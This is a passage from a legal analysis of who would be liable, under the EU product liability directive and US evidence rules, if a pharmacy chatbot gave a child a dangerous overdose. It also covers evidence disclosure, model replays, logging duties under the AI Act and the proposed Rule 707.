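- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
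- The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. The developer's safer next version therefore wouldn't be enough to win the case.

The chain would probably lose in the systematic version. In the rare version, it could present 9,998 safe reruns and argue that the public can't expect perfection. A bottler can't defend itself by pointing to the bottles that didn't explode, but the chain could argue that every customer used the same product and that a court should judge it as a whole. The family has the stronger case, since a pharmacy could easily have prevented the error and its customers include parents of small children. But the directive doesn't specify how rare a dangerous answer must be before the public must accept it.

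The parent's mistake might not reduce the child's compensation either. A court can reduce it because of the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm. The parent who measured out the dose is, on a natural reading, a third party.

### Getting the evidence and filling the gaps

The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but most of the evidence is on the companies' computers. If the family makes a plausible case, the court must order the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they have, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A screenshot of the answer and the hospital's records would probably be enough to make the case plausible.

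It is less clear whether a court can order a replay. According to the directive's preamble, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, but running a model 10,000 times goes further than that. A court might instead order the companies to let an expert use the model under conditions that protect trade secrets. The family has a good reason to sue the developer as well as the chain, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, and if the family sues only the chain, it may not get the weights at all.

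If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule, or that an "obvious malfunction" caused the injury during normal use. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A chatbot recommending a tenfold overdose for a child is arguably just as obvious a malfunction, in which case the failure rate would hardly matter. An exact replay would help the family here by proving that the answer came from the chatbot and not from an edited screenshot.

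If the family establishes a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Liver damage after a paracetamol overdose should count as typical.

A further presumption helps people who face excessive difficulty in proving their case because the technology is complex. They only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning and says that claimants needn't explain how the AI system works. A company that offers full access to a replayable system could argue that the family no longer faces such difficulty. The family would lose little if that argument succeeded, since in the systematic version a few dozen reruns would prove the defect directly. The presumption matters much more if the weights are gone, because the system can't be rerun.

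The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, they could show that the logged conversation never contained the answer in the screenshot.

### A defect nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew. The relevant period runs until the product leaves the manufacturer's control, which may be a long time for a chatbot that receives updates.

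This defence is much narrower than a plea of reasonable care. Suppose the companies ran the parent's question 1,000 times in the rare version and saw no overdose. A court might accept that as reasonable testing, but the defect was still discoverable, because more runs would probably have found it. The companies can't rely on nobody having known the seed in advance, because the defence requires that the defect, not just this particular answer, was undiscoverable.

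Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1995, under the previous directive, after a mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a girl. The manufacturer said it had no way to find the flaw in that bottle. The court rejected this defence because the danger of flawed bottles was well known, even if nobody could detect every one. The danger that a language model will state a wrong number is at least as well known.

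Under the directive, a company normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, but it can't use this defence if the defect is due to software that it still controls. Software companies can still use the separate defence that a defect was undiscoverable, unless national law excludes it.

### National laws are not all ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and another twelve had drafts. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) lists the German Bundestag's vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed and applies from 9 December. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product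 Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November. Where a country misses the deadline, the family can't simply enforce the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret the old law in line with it as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence of undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for almost everything except genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose easing the conditions for claimants who struggle with technical complexity, but it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

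Separate national rules still govern negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### Logs that companies must keep

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The pharmacy chatbot might not be high-risk, but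 if regulators treated it as a medical device, the later date would probably apply.

The logs required by the EU AI Act might not be enough for an exact replay. The Act requires records that help to identify risks and monitor how a system works, but it doesn't mention random seeds or batch sizes. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because the EU product liability directive gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible.

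Once the logging duties apply, a chatbot that lacks the required means of logging will break a safety rule, so a court must presume that it is defective. A company that kept proper logs and deleted them after the legal minimum period is in a better position, because it only has to disclose the evidence it still has. The family could still rely on the presumption for technically complex cases. They might also benefit from another family's lawsuit, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Copies of a chatbot with the same weights and instructions are more alike than physical products in the same series.

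In American federal courts, the consequences of losing a log depend on when and why the company lost it. A judge may order measures to remedy the harm to the other side if the company should have kept electronic records because it expected a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace them. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The pharmacy chain would risk that presumption if it deleted its hidden instructions after the parent complained, but not if it had already lost them in an ordinary update.

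### Replays as evidence in American courts

The United States has considered a special rule for evidence produced by AI. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that AI output can be equivalent to an expert's opinion, yet nobody can cross-examine it. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to such output as to a human expert. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

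The draft rule wouldn't cover the chatbot's answer, because the family offers it as the cause of the child's injury, not as evidence that 50 millilitres is the right dose. They only have to prove that the chatbot gave the answer. It would be different if they asked an AI system to read 10,000 reruns and report what caused the overdoses, without calling an expert, because the court would then need to know whether that system's analysis was reliable.

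In its draft notes, the committee suggests asking what records a system keeps and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". It sensibly treats validation tests and low error rates as separate evidence of reliability, since a broken model can be perfectly reproducible.

Furman's committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes and is holding it in reserve. A party who says that AI fabricated evidence would first have to offer some proof. The other side would then have to show that the evidence is more likely than not genuine. If the chain challenged the parent's screenshot in this way, a matching replay would usually settle whether it was genuine. A replay that didn't match would be harder to interpret, because the log might be incomplete.

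Neither draft is close to becoming law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 for the time being, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, lawyers who want to use reruns will normally need an expert who can explain how the reruns were done and defend the choice of seeds.

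### Paying without being to blame

A chatbot may injure a child even though the companies tested it thoroughly and added a dose limit, and deserve no blame. A negligence claim would probably fail, and the family would often bear the loss. Under the European Union's directive, the chain and the developer would probably have to pay, because the answer was dangerously wrong and the defect was discoverable in principle. A judgment against them wouldn't mean that anyone at either company had behaved badly.

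Making the companies pay can be fair because they can spread the cost. Suppose the dose limit lets through one overdose in five million answers, one parent in ten follows such advice, and the resulting bill is $50,000. The expected loss is then $5,000 per five million answers, or a tenth of a cent per answer. Customers would not notice a price increase that small, while a $50,000 bill might ruin a family.

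A contract between the companies can also determine which of them ultimately pays, even if the other one was careless, though it can't reduce what they owe the child.

Blame matters again when an American jury considers punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and not just to compensate the victim. In California, the family would need clear and convincing evidence of something much worse than carelessness, such as a conscious disregard for safety. New reruns can't prove that the chain saw the overdoses in its own tests and launched the chatbot anyway, so the family needs the original test results or a witness who saw them.
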